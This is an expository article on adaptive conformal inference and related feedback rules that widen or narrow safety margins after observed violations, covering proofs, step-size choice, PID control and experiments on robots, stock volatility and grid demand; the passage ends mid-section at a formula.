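# Adjusting a system's caution from the violations it observes

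## What does it mean to adjust caution from observed violations?

Many machines work close to a limit they should not cross, and they keep an adjustable distance from it, called a safety margin. Often an engineer picks the margin once. Some systems instead set it by feedback, widening it after they observe a violation of the limit and narrowing it while they observe none.

A mobile robot crossing a busy hall might have to stay at least half a metre from people. Its forecasts of where people will step are imperfect, so its planner aims for a gap of 80 centimetres, which leaves a margin of 30. The robot measures the actual gap several times a second. If the gap is below half a metre, the software records a violation and increases the margin. Otherwise, it reduces the margin slightly. As long as no violations occur, the robot passes closer and closer to people and takes shorter routes. After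 the next violation, it aims to keep farther away again.

Every loop of this kind has four parts. There is a margin, here the spare 30 centimetres. There is a definition of a violation, here a gap below half a metre. There is a target rate, written α, which is the share of violations the designer accepts over the long run. And there is an update rule, which turns each outcome into a new margin. In words, the usual rule is: new margin = old margin + step size × (violation − target rate), where "violation" is 1 if one occurred and 0 if not. In symbols:

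mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + η (vₜ − α)

The step size η sets how far one outcome moves the margin. With α = 0.1 and η = 10 centimetres, a violation adds 9 centimetres and a clean outcome removes 1. Nine clean outcomes undo one violation, so the margin stays level over time only if about one outcome in ten is a violation. With a target of zero, the margin could only grow, until the robot stood still. The rule also narrows the margin whenever no violation is recorded, whatever the reason, which can lead to premature relaxation, a loosening of caution that the evidence does not yet justify.

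The signs in the update rule depend on whether a larger value of the adjusted variable means more caution or less. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) uses the signs above for a threshold on forecast errors, which rises after a miss. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) reverses them. It adjusts the target miss rate at each step with the formula αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ), which lowers the rate after a miss. A lower rate means a wider range of predicted outcomes, so this is also a move towards caution. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) uses both conventions. A large value of its control variable λ means aggressive decisions in the theory, but careful ones in the experiment with a robot among pedestrians.

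The definition of a violation needs the same care. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tests a loop much like the one above in simulation and on a four-legged robot. It defines clearance as the distance between the centres of robot and pedestrian, minus the radius of each (35 and 25 centimetres). The goal is to keep the share of moments with too little clearance near a target, but the loop counts forecast misses instead. A forecast miss occurs when pedestrians end up further from their predicted positions than the current threshold allows. The planner then adds that threshold to the required clearance when it checks a path.

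Forecast misses and breaches do not always occur together. A pedestrian who veers away from the robot produces a forecast miss but no danger, while one whom the camera has lost can produce a breach with no recorded forecast miss. Guo and colleagues account for this explicitly in their bound on the breach rate, which is the sum of the target rate, a term that shrinks as the run gets longer, and the share of steps at which the robot had lost track of someone or had no path that passed the check. The theory places no limit on that last share.

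Their simulations also illustrate the problems caused by a margin that is too small or too large. With eight pedestrians walking towards the robot, a planner that reacted only to people's current positions collided in every run. Another method that also adapted its margin online produced such large safety regions that the robot needed 102 seconds on average, against 39 for CoCoNav, and never reached its goal within the time limit. These differences are large, though each figure comes from only ten runs, too few for small differences between methods to mean much.

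### Margins fixed in advance

The older approach is to choose the margin before the system starts and leave it alone. One way is to plan for the worst case. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) sets out the formula that the safety standard ISO 13855 prescribes for the distance between a hazard and the light curtain or other sensor that guards it:

S = K·T + C

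K is the speed at which a person might approach, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second for someone walking. T is the time the machine needs to stop, and C allows for how far a body can intrude before the sensor detects it. A machine that takes half a second to stop therefore needs a margin of 80 centimetres before C is added. A major advantage of this kind of margin is that nobody has to come too close before it reaches the right size.

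Protecting people from a collaborative robot takes up space and slows the robot down. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of German system integrators in which 75% of respondents said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. A large protective zone lets the robot arm move fast, but passers-by keep walking into it and stopping the arm. Shrinking the zone avoids those stops but forces the arm to move more slowly. The best size depends on foot traffic, which is unknown when the cell is new.

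Bajrami and colleagues filmed two working factory cells over several shifts and found that operators stood in a compact area in front of the workpiece and rarely entered the rest of the zone. For one cell, they proposed cutting the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, about 17%, which still met the separation requirement. Across both cells, productivity rose by 9% on average. This was a single adjustment based on where people stood, not on violations, and a safety engineer reviewed it before anything changed. They also found companies reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment.

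A worst-case margin holds under changing conditions as long as the assumed worst case is still the worst. With humanoid robots, it may not be. The standard formula assumes that a person approaches a stationary hazard, but a humanoid can also walk towards the barrier, making the closing speed the sum of their speeds. Its stopping time also depends on where it is in its stride.

### Margins from a calibration sample

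The other way to fix a margin in advance is to measure past errors and make the margin large enough to cover most of them. Split conformal prediction is the standard method, and much of the later theory starts from it. In the procedure Angelopoulos and colleagues describe, the analyst first fits a forecasting model to one half of the data. For each case in the other half, the calibration sample, the analyst computes a score that is larger the worse the forecast fits. The simplest score is the absolute gap between forecast and outcome. The analyst then sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the quantile q̂. For a new case, the prediction set contains every outcome whose score would be at most q̂.

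With 99 calibration errors and α = 0.1, q̂ is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 40 centimetres, the prediction set is the forecast plus or minus 40 centimetres, and a robot can use that distance as its margin. The method guarantees coverage, meaning that the set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the sets are then wide because the errors are large.

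The argument depends on exchangeability, the condition that the data were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition. Under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among the 99 old errors and itself, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, though ties complicate this slightly. Because the argument uses only ranks, it needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

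The coverage guarantee fails when the process being forecast changes, because new errors no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration errors. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts daily visitors to a website, with a calibration sample from January to November. On 1 December a viral video features the site and permanently triples its traffic. Every forecast is now far too low, and the quantile computed from the old errors no longer applies to the new ones. The paper also describes a milder problem, which is that successive days usually resemble each other. This too violates exchangeability, but it reduces coverage only slightly as long as the process is stable and the dependence between days fades quickly.

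Gibbs and Candès demonstrate this on stock prices. They predicted daily volatility with a target coverage of 90%, and compared their adaptive rule with a version that updated its scores using the last 1,250 trading days but kept its target miss rate fixed. During the 2008 financial crisis, the fixed version failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, while the adaptive one stayed near its target. They chose the four stocks in their main comparison from a set of twelve because the fixed version clearly failed on them, so the comparison is good evidence that such failures happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

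In some settings, the system itself changes the world. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* that earlier work calibrated a robot's clearance on simulated crowds with no robot in them. People move differently around a robot, and differently again when it changes its route, so each new plan alters the errors that the clearance was meant to cover. Calibrating on a larger sample of crowds without a robot would not help.

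### Chance constraints

Engineers had a language for tolerated violations long before these feedback rules. Andrieu, Cohen and Vázquez-Abad (2007), in *Stochastic Programming with Probability Constraints*, use the example of a pressure that must not pass a dangerous level. A designer can demand that it almost never does, which may make the operation ruinously expensive or impossible. Or the designer can demand that the average pressure stay below the level, which is convenient mathematically but leaves unclear how often the pressure will exceed it. The remaining option is a chance constraint, a cap on the probability of a violation:

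P(θ(u, ξ) ≤ c) ≥ 1 − α

Here u is the decision, ξ the random influences, θ the resulting pressure and c the dangerous level. The level c is a technical fact, but the accepted risk α can be negotiated.

Chance constraints are common in model predictive control, where a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and then plans again. The usual motive, given in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2018), is that planning for the worst disturbance can be needlessly conservative where some violations are allowed. The controller often works with a stricter limit than the true one, and the difference is a safety margin, which control engineers call constraint tightening. Choosing the size of this margin is the hard part, according to *Online Constraint Tightening in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2023). For a linear system with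 normally distributed disturbances, a formula gives the size. For other distributions, general inequalities give a safe value, computed from a worst-case size for the disturbance. The controller can also update the tightening while the system runs, which brings back the feedback loop.

### Rate, severity and momentary risk

The feedback loop adjusts caution to control the count of observed violations. This is easily confused with a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a violation before the outcome is known. Neither the count nor the probability measures how bad a violation is.

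When the loop records violations as 1 or 0, it discards their severity. A robot that comes a centimetre too close and a robot that knocks someone over both add 1. Andrieu and colleagues think this is right for some failures and wrong for others. The size of the excess does not matter if passing a threshold is fatal, but when a power company cannot meet demand, it matters a great deal how much goes unmet and for how long. For failures of the second kind, they recommend conditional value at risk, the average outcome in a chosen fraction of the worst cases. A quantile is not enough because, as *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021) notes, it is insensitive to the shape of the distribution beyond it. The worst 1% of outcomes could become ten times worse without changing the 99th percentile. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement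 Learning* (2022) points out that, in systems that learn by trial and reward, a limit on average cost does not in general control extreme costs, and the designer has to choose a penalty that targets either their probability or their severity.

The gap between the long-run rate and the current risk is less obvious and probably more dangerous. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes an algorithm that ignores the data. On a share 1 − α of the steps it outputs the largest possible prediction set, which cannot miss, and on the rest it outputs a set so small that it nearly always misses. Its long-run miss rate is on target, but the chance of a miss at any given step is either zero or close to one. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a version of this algorithm as an experimental baseline to show that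 a perfect coverage record can mean very little.

Nobody would deploy that algorithm, but serious rules share some of its behaviour. Angelopoulos and colleagues state a theorem about the update rule above with a constant step size. Even on independent data from a source that never changes, the probability of covering the next outcome never settles, and it keeps returning arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues object to adaptive margins for crowd navigation because the promised safety rate is an average reached only after a long run of encounters with people, and the people in the early encounters are exposed to whatever the margin happens to be.

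A system can also have exactly the right margin at every step and still miss its target count of violations. If the true chance of a violation is 10% at each of 1,000 independent steps, the expected count is 100, but chance alone would typically move it nine or ten away from that. A rule that has to keep the count closer to 100 must compensate for chance, making the margin too wide after an unlucky run and too narrow after a lucky one. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) proves a similar result for prediction sets: a strict enough long-run requirement forces even exactly calibrated sets away from the ideal set at some steps, and the number of such steps grows with the total number of steps.

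## How does the basic update rule hold the violation rate at its target?

Adaptive conformal inference keeps the ordinary conformal procedure and changes one number in it. The forecaster still scores past errors and uses a quantile of them as the cut-off for the prediction set. The ordinary method always takes the 1 − α quantile, while the adaptive one takes the 1 − αₜ quantile, and the working level αₜ moves after every outcome. Gibbs and Candès reason that when the data drift, a level of 0.1 may stop producing a 10% miss rate, but some other level will usually produce it. If forecast errors have grown, that level might be 0.03. Nobody knows it in advance and it may keep moving, so the forecaster approaches it by trial and error:

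αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the prediction set and 0 if it fell inside. With a target of α = 0.1 and a step size of γ = 0.005, the values Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

Suppose the forecaster keeps the last 1,250 errors. At a level of 0.1, the cut-off is the 1,125th smallest error. A miss lowers the level to 0.0955 and moves the cut-off to the 1,131st smallest. Nine successes then bring the cut-off back to the 1,125th. How much the miss widens the set depends on the gap between those two errors. A move of six ranks may barely change the width in the middle of the list but change it a lot near the top, where the errors are large and sparse.

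Stocker and colleagues survey other methods for handling drifting data. These methods work on the sample of past errors by giving some errors more weight, discarding old ones or treating whole blocks of data as exchangeable. Adaptive conformal inference adds feedback from misses and works with any sample. Gibbs and Candès also tried a smoother version that responds to a weighted average of past misses instead of the latest outcome, and found almost identical results. A rule of the same form sets how cautiously mobile networks transmit data.

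### The proof

The long-run guarantee can be proved in a few lines of arithmetic, starting with the fact that the working level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When the level is below 0, the forecaster needs a quantile above 100%. Gibbs and Candès define that quantile as infinite, so the prediction set contains every possible outcome, a miss is impossible, and the next update raises the level. The level can therefore fall only when it is at 0 or above, and because one update moves it by less than γ, it never drops below −γ. When the level is above 1, the set is empty, so a miss is certain and the next update lowers the level. By the same reasoning, it never rises above 1 + γ.

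Now add up all the updates in a run of T steps. Each one is the difference between two successive levels, so the intermediate levels cancel and only the first and last remain. If M is the number of misses, then

final level − α₁ = γ(αT − M)

Dividing by γT and rearranging gives

M/T − α = (α₁ − final level) / (γT)

The left side is the gap between the actual miss rate and the target. On the right, the final level lies between −γ and 1 + γ, so it cannot be further from α₁ than max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ. Hence

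|M/T − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT)

With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T, so the number of misses never differs from its target by more than 181, however long the run. The limit of 181 applies to having too few misses, because the level has a lot of room to rise from 0.1 to 1. It has much less room to fall, so by the same equation the number of misses can exceed the target by at most 21.

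| Steps | Bound on the gap | Miss rate at least | Miss rate at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.181 | 0% | 12.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.0181 | 8.19% | 10.21% |
| 100,000 | 0.00181 | 9.82% | 10.02% |

The equation also gives the number of extra misses that occur while the level adjusts. Suppose errors have grown, and the level has to move from 0.1 to 0.02 before the forecaster misses only 10% of the time. By the time it gets there, the forecaster will have recorded exactly 0.08/0.005 = 16 more misses than the target. A larger step size would reduce that number but make the level fluctuate more afterwards. Gibbs and Candès use a similar calculation to argue that their bound is close to the best possible for the period just after the start, unless the forecaster knows something about how good the initial level is.

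It also follows that the current level depends only on how many misses there have been, not on when they happened. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, point out that the rule is what control engineers call an integrator, because the level is a running total of all past deviations from the target, even though each update uses only the latest outcome. This makes the rule correct itself, since a large enough excess of misses or successes eventually forces the opposite outcome.

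### Why the data do not matter, and what does

This argument doesn't use probability, so the bound is the same whether the outcomes come from a stable source, a drifting one, or an opponent who sees each prediction set before choosing the outcome. Ordinary conformal prediction needs exchangeability because its guarantee is about the next outcome. The rule here only limits the number of misses, which it controls directly by widening the set until they stop.

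The proof requires the forecaster to output the full set when the level is 0 or below and the empty set when it is 1 or above. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström, 2024) shows that the bound still holds if the sets at levels in between are completely random, so a forecaster with no skill can satisfy the guarantee.

They argue that the sets should at least be nested, meaning that a more confident set includes everything a less confident one does. Otherwise, a diagnostic model could rule out "healthy" at 90% confidence and list it as a possibility at 70%. The requirement is sensible, but the proof works without it.

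A forecaster can always avoid a violation by predicting the full set, which includes every possible outcome. A machine may have no setting that rules out violations. Someone can walk into a robot even after it stops, so a violation can occur at its most cautious setting. The level could then keep falling past −γ, and the bound would no longer apply. Guo and colleagues' bound for a robot among pedestrians has to add the steps at which no path passed the safety check. Anyone applying the guarantee to a physical system therefore needs to show that the system has a setting at which violations cannot occur.

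### The stock-volatility experiment

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on stock-market volatility, in the comparison where a fixed level failed on Fannie Mae in 2008. They measured a day's volatility as the square of the stock's return. They forecast it with a GARCH(1,1) model, a common tool in economics that combines the latest volatility with the model's previous estimate, and refitted the model each day to the last 1,250 trading days, about five years. The score was the size of the forecast error divided by the forecast, so a given error counted for less when the forecast was high. The fixed and updated versions both took their cut-off from the last 1,250 scores and started with a level of 0.1, which only the updated version changed.

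An average over the whole run would hide long periods of failure, so they calculated local coverage, the share of successes in a 500-day window around each date. Local coverage varies somewhat by chance even if every day has exactly a 10% chance of a miss. To show how much, they also plotted local coverage for simulated independent misses with that probability. On the four stocks in the main comparison, the adaptive version stayed within the range expected from chance, while the fixed version went far outside it. They report that the adaptive version also did well on the other eight.

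The fixed version also took in new errors every day, but this wasn't enough because the sample turns over much more slowly than the feedback works. Stocker and colleagues explain that volatility comes in clusters, with turbulent days tending to follow turbulent days. When a cluster begins, most of the stored errors come from calmer times. A month has about 21 trading days, so a month of crisis replaces less than 2% of a 1,250-day window. If all 21 days were misses, however, the adaptive rule would lower the level from 0.1 to 0.0055, and the cut-off would be close to the largest error on file.

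The local coverage plots are less informative about short periods. At the target rate, a 500-day window contains 50 misses, and its local coverage would be the same even if all 50 fell within ten consecutive weeks.

The result also depended on the choice of score. When Gibbs and Candès used the raw forecast error instead of the relative one, the adaptive version's local coverage swung much further from 90%, although a larger step size helped somewhat. The long-run bound was the same for both scores, since it depends only on the starting level, the step size and the length of the run. Most of the good local coverage in the main experiment therefore came from the score's fairly stable distribution rather than from the guarantee.

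They ran a second test on the 2020 US presidential election, predicting Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 counties, one after another. They ordered the counties by time zone, from east to west, and randomly within each zone. With a fixed level, coverage dropped sharply whenever the sequence crossed into a new time zone, while the adaptive version kept it near 90% throughout. The sequence imitates election night only roughly, because how fast a county reports also depends on its size.

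### What the long-run guarantee leaves open

The guarantee concerns only the number of misses, so it allows them to come all at once. If 900 successes are followed by 100 misses, the working level climbs from 0.1 to 0.55 and then falls back to 0.1. The overall miss rate is exactly 10%, which matches the target, even though the forecaster was wrong 100 times in a row. Even at the start, before the level has had time to climb, the forecaster can miss 23 times in a row before the level drops below zero and the full set ends the run.

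The full set, however, is useless as a forecast. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that, without any assumptions about the data, only infinitely wide intervals could ensure coverage at every moment. Adaptive conformal inference produces such intervals when its level falls below zero. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström predicted quality scores for 6,397 wines, with a step size chosen to keep the miss rate within one percentage point of 10%. About 5 of the intervals were infinite with a conformal predictor, and about 14 with ordinary least-squares intervals. Both versions missed 9.9% of the time. Infinite intervals were rare in both versions, but they follow runs of misses, so they tend to appear when someone most needs a usable forecast.

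A forecaster can avoid them by adjusting the cut-off itself, in the units of the score, instead of the level, so that it rises by a finite amount after each miss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a similar bound for this version. If no score is larger than b in size and the cut-off starts at zero, the miss rate is within (b + η)/(ηT) of the target. The forecaster doesn't need to know b, but a larger b allows more misses while the cut-off catches up.

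The empty set is a stranger feature, especially where misses are dangerous. If misses stay too rare for long enough, the level passes 1 and the forecaster outputs the empty set, which is certain to miss. This happens because the rule corrects a miss rate below the target just as it corrects one above it. A designer who regards 10% as a maximum would be happy with 2%, but a rule with a 10% target raises the rate back toward 10%.

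The guarantee also doesn't limit the risk at any given moment. In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) distinguish the gap of the average from the average of the gaps. The earlier forecaster, who ignores the data and outputs the full set 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise, shows the difference. Average coverage equals the 90% target, so the gap of the average is zero. But coverage is 10 points too high on nine steps out of ten and 90 points too low on the tenth, so the average gap is 18 points. A small average gap implies a small gap in the long-run average, but the reverse isn't true. Liang and colleagues therefore measure methods by the average gap, which requires assumptions. They assume that the data points are independent, though their distribution may change.

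Gibbs and Candès also have a result about momentary risk, which applies if the data source switches between hidden states in a regular way and the rule has been running for a long time. In the simplest case, the average squared distance between the true chance of a miss and its target is at most

(1 + γ)/γ × (average movement of the ideal level per step) + γ/2

If the ideal level never moves and γ = 0.005, this bound is 0.0025, so the chance of a miss is typically within about 5 percentage points of 10%. If the ideal level moves by just 0.0001 per step on average, the 5 points rise to 15. These are upper limits and the rule may do much better, but the guarantee for any single moment weakens quickly once the data drift.

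Some of this variation arises because the rule compensates for chance, as any rule with a strict enough long-run guarantee must. Over 10 million steps, chance alone would typically move the number of misses about 950 away from its target, but adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size has to keep it within 181. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* shows that a requirement adds little to the error on stable data if it lets the count drift in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, as chance does, but a stricter requirement adds more.

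The paper also proposes a different algorithm, which uses ordinary split conformal sets unless the next outcome could push the count outside a permitted band, in which case it outputs the full or the empty set. In simulations of 250,000 steps on stable data, its sets stayed closer to the ideal than those of adaptive conformal inference with a shrinking step size and the same long-run guarantee.

### The rule as gradient descent

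The update looks like a simple bookkeeping device, but it is also a standard optimization method. Let q be the cut-off and s the score of the next outcome. The quantile loss, also known as the pinball loss, is

(1 − α)(s − q) if s > q, and α(q − s) otherwise

With α = 0.1, the loss is 0.9 for each centimetre by which the cut-off is too low and 0.1 for each centimetre by which it is too high. Raising the cut-off slightly therefore lowers the loss by 0.9 per centimetre if the outcome is a miss and raises it by 0.1 per centimetre if it is not. The expected decrease and increase are equal when the chance of a miss is 10%, so the cut-off with the lowest expected loss is the 90% quantile of the scores.

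Gradient descent moves a variable in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount proportional to the slope. After a miss, the slope is −(1 − α), so the cut-off rises by η(1 − α). After a success, the slope is α, so the cut-off falls by ηα. This is the update rule for the margin. Adaptive conformal inference does the same on the scale of levels. The size of a miss has no effect on the update because the loss consists of two straight lines, each with a constant slope.

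Online learning theory usually measures success by regret, the total loss minus the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Gibbs and Candès mention regret only in passing, because a fixed level is a poor standard when the ideal level keeps moving. Low regret also does not ensure the right miss rate. If every score is exactly 40 centimetres and the cut-off at step t is 40 − 1/t, every outcome is a miss even though the loss soon becomes tiny.

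*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* proves that controlling a different quantity, linearized regret, is enough to hold the miss rate at its target. Linearized regret replaces each loss with a straight line that has the same slope at the current cut-off. Only the slopes then matter, and their sum is the difference between the target number of misses and the actual number.

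### The rule as a repeated game

*Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (Principato and Stoltz, 2026) treats forecasting as a game against an opponent. In each round, the forecaster picks a level and the opponent picks an outcome. The result is a pair of numbers that record whether there was a miss and how long the prediction interval was. David Blackwell's 1956 theory of approachability describes when a player can force the average of such results towards a chosen target, whatever the opponent does. The forecaster can always keep the miss rate to at most α by alternating between full and empty sets in the right proportion, but it is difficult to keep the intervals short as well.

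Principato and Stoltz cite an analysis by Zaffran and colleagues, which found that adaptive conformal inference produces longer intervals on average than necessary when the data are exchangeable. The excess grows with the step size, though the proof relies on a simplifying assumption. Principato and Stoltz's own strategy first forecasts the probabilities of the opponent's next move, then picks the least cautious level that would keep the miss rate at or below α if the forecast were right. In the long run, it meets the miss-rate target on any data. If the data are exchangeable, its average interval length also approaches that of ordinary conformal prediction, except in some borderline cases. Against an opponent who can choose anything, it guarantees only that the intervals are no longer than the maximum length.

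## How fast should caution change, and what if outcomes arrive late?

The step size γ sets how long the basic rule takes to respond to a change. In a simplified calculation without randomness by Gibbs and Candès, the gap between the miss rate and its target is multiplied by roughly 1 − γ at each step. The gap halves every 139 steps with γ = 0.005 and every 14 steps with γ = 0.05. For a daily stock forecast, these halving times are more than six months and less than three weeks of trading.

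Large steps make caution swing. With γ = 0.1 and a target of 10%, a miss lowers the working level by 0.09, so two misses in a row take it from 0.1 to −0.08, and at least the next eight prediction sets are infinite. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw this in their paper on PID control when they forecast Amazon's share price from 2006 to 2014. With γ = 0.005, the coverage of adaptive conformal inference fluctuated around 90%. With γ = 0.1, it stayed very close to 90%, but only because the rule kept returning infinite sets, which made the forecasts less useful.

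With very small steps, the level hardly moves, and Gibbs and Candès found that the rule then performs much like one with a fixed level. They chose a step size of 0.005 because it kept the level fairly stable while still letting it follow the shifts in their data.

### The best step for a given amount of drift

Their bound on momentary risk gives a more principled answer. With D for the average movement of the ideal level per step, the bound in its simplest form is

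(1 + γ)/γ × D + γ/2

The first term is the cost of lagging behind the ideal level, and it falls as γ grows. The second is the cost of jumping about, and it rises with γ. The sum is smallest at

γ = √(2D)

The best step size therefore grows with the square root of the drift, so if the data drift 100 times as fast, the best step size is only 10 times as large. If D is 0.0001, the best step size is about 0.014. The bound then puts the chance of a miss typically within 12 percentage points of its target, compared with 15 for γ = 0.005. A step size of 0.005 would be best if the ideal level moved by about 0.0125 over 1,000 steps.

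Gibbs and Candès say the formula can't be used directly because nobody observes the ideal level. D is also an average, and real drift often comes in bursts, so a step that suits the average may be too large in calm periods and too small during bursts. In practice people tune the step by hand, which *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* describes as a weakness of existing methods.

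### Steps that shrink over time

If the source of the data never changes, a rule needs large steps only at the start. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shrinks the cut-off's steps over time, for example as ηₜ = t^(−0.6). The steps must add up to infinity, so that the cut-off can reach the right value from any starting point, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the random jumps die out. If the data are also independent and come from an unchanging source, the cut-off converges to the true quantile and the chance of a miss converges to its target, whereas with a constant step both keep fluctuating.

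The long-run guarantee still holds for arbitrary data, but it is weaker. If no score is larger than B, the miss rate after T steps is within (B + η₁)/(η_T × T) of the target. For B = 1 and 10,000 steps, this bound is about 5 percentage points with the shrinking step above and 0.2 percentage points with a constant step of 0.05.

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared these two steps on electricity demand in New South Wales, holding back half the data to estimate the chance of a miss at each moment. That chance stayed close to 10% with the shrinking step but kept fluctuating with the constant one. The share of misses in the last 1,000 steps was nevertheless steadier with the constant step, because that rule overcorrects. After a few misses in a row, even if they were bad luck, it makes the set so wide that the next outcome can't miss. Someone who monitored only the recent miss rate would therefore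 have preferred the constant step, even though its sets were less reliable.

Shrinking steps are risky when change comes late. By step 10,000, the step above has fallen to 0.004. If errors then grow and the cut-off has to rise by 0.2, it takes about 56 misses to get there, compared with 5 at a constant step of 0.05. The designer can reset the step to a larger value after a suspected change, but someone has to notice the change first. The guarantee still holds with resets, but its bound grows with the number of them, so they have to be rare relative to the length of the run.

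### PID control

Conformal PID control still uses feedback from misses, and adds two other sources of information. It is named after the standard industrial controller, which combines proportional, integral and derivative terms.

The proportional term is the basic rule applied to the cut-off, and it responds to the latest outcome. The integral term responds to the running total of misses above or below the target. The basic rule also keeps such a total, but every extra miss moves the cut-off by the same amount. The integral term is nonlinear, so it moves the cut-off little while the total is small and increasingly more as the total grows. In an ordinary controller, the derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. Angelopoulos and colleagues replace it with a "scorecaster", a second model that forecasts the next score, so the cut-off can rise before any miss occurs.

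The long-run guarantee holds for any scorecaster, even a bad one, because the integral term eventually overrides it, but this can be slow to take effect. The paper's integral term is a tangent curve that allows a total of about t/log t extra misses, up to a constant factor, before it takes over. The guaranteed bound on the gap between the actual and target miss rates then shrinks only in proportion to 1/log T, so halving the bound reached at 1,000 steps takes a million steps. Allowing these extra misses reduces the number of forced corrections.

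The scorecaster did well on forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California four weeks ahead. The official American forecast combined the predictions of many models, and deaths fell outside its 80% ranges in 8 of 10 weeks during the winter wave of 2020–21. They fell outside the PID version's ranges in 3. Most states went through the wave at about the same time, and the scorecaster could learn from the errors in all of them. Ten weeks in one state is a small sample, though the paper reports similar improvements elsewhere.

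A scorecaster helps only if the errors follow a pattern that the original forecast missed. On some of the Amazon forecasts, it added noise and made both the coverage and the sets less stable. The integral term steadied coverage for most of a test on Google's share price, but less so towards the end. The authors attribute this partly to the term's running total, which covers the whole history and so can be close to zero while recent coverage is poor.

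### Several controllers in parallel

PID control has more settings than the basic rule. One way to avoid choosing them is to run many versions at once and give more weight to those that do well. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods of this kind, AgACI and DtACI, which combine copies of adaptive conformal inference with different step sizes. It also introduces PID-Expert, which combines PID controllers in the same way.

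Each controller in PID-Expert keeps its own record of misses and proposes its own cut-off, and the forecaster uses a weighted average of the proposals. After each outcome, every controller receives a loss:

loss = interval width (rescaled) + λ × (1 if its interval missed, 0 if not)

Controllers with lower losses gain weight, but every controller keeps a small minimum weight so that one that did badly in calm conditions can recover quickly when conditions change. A separate feedback rule raises the penalty λ when the combined interval misses and lowers it otherwise. This rule is necessary because an average of cut-offs can miss more or less often than the controllers behind it. The basic rule's guarantee is unconditional, but Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the combination's long-run miss rate only under a stability condition.

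In one simulation, 343 controllers ran on the same forecasts with a target coverage of 90%. All of them covered between 90.1% and 90.9% of outcomes, so coverage gave almost no reason to prefer one to another. A standard controller chosen in advance had an average width of 0.360, and PID-Expert had 0.352. The narrowest controller with adequate coverage had 0.348, but nobody could have identified it beforehand. PID-Expert was only about 2% narrower than the standard controller, so its main advantage here is that nobody has to choose the settings.

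### Learning the pattern of the errors

In *Online Conformal Prediction via Online Optimization*, Areces, Mohri and colleagues (2025) question whether the rule's state should be a single number. They make the cut-off a weighted sum of the last few scores plus a constant, and adjust the weights and the constant by gradient descent on the quantile loss. The constant follows the basic rule, while the weights let the cut-off rise as soon as a large error occurs, even if that error was not a miss.

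The long-run guarantee holds for any bounded scores. If the right cut-off is a linear function of recent scores, the chance of a miss at each step also converges to its target, provided the step size shrinks suitably. As before, faster shrinking speeds up this convergence but weakens the long-run guarantee, which guarantees nothing when the step shrinks as fast as 1/t.

The researchers tested the method on the Texas electricity grid and registered the design publicly before the data existed. The grid operator publishes forecast and actual demand every five minutes, and the score was the gap between them. The test ran from 18 December 2024 to 4 January 2025 and produced about 5,000 scores. The researchers tuned their own method on data from the two weeks before registration but tuned the competing methods on the test data, which gave those methods an advantage.

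Their method still produced sets with an average size of 691, against 779 for the best PID version, 978 for the basic rule applied to the cut-off and 1,118 for adaptive conformal inference. All the methods covered at least 88% of outcomes. The new method also did better in all 78 registered statistical tests. Those tests share the same 18 days of data, so they are much weaker evidence than 78 separate confirmations, but the registration rules out the possibility that the researchers picked a favourable dataset or setting afterwards.

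Successive errors on the Texas grid had a correlation of 0.94, so each error was highly predictable from the one before. For one set of forecasts of Microsoft's share price, the correlation was only 0.19, and the new method did no better than the older ones.

### When outcomes arrive late

A forecast for five days ahead can't be checked for five days, and in the meantime the forecaster has to issue more forecasts. Gibbs and Candès listed such delays as an open problem. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse the case in which every outcome arrives, but always τ steps after the forecast. (Outcomes that never arrive cause different problems.) Their update is

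αₜ₊τ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

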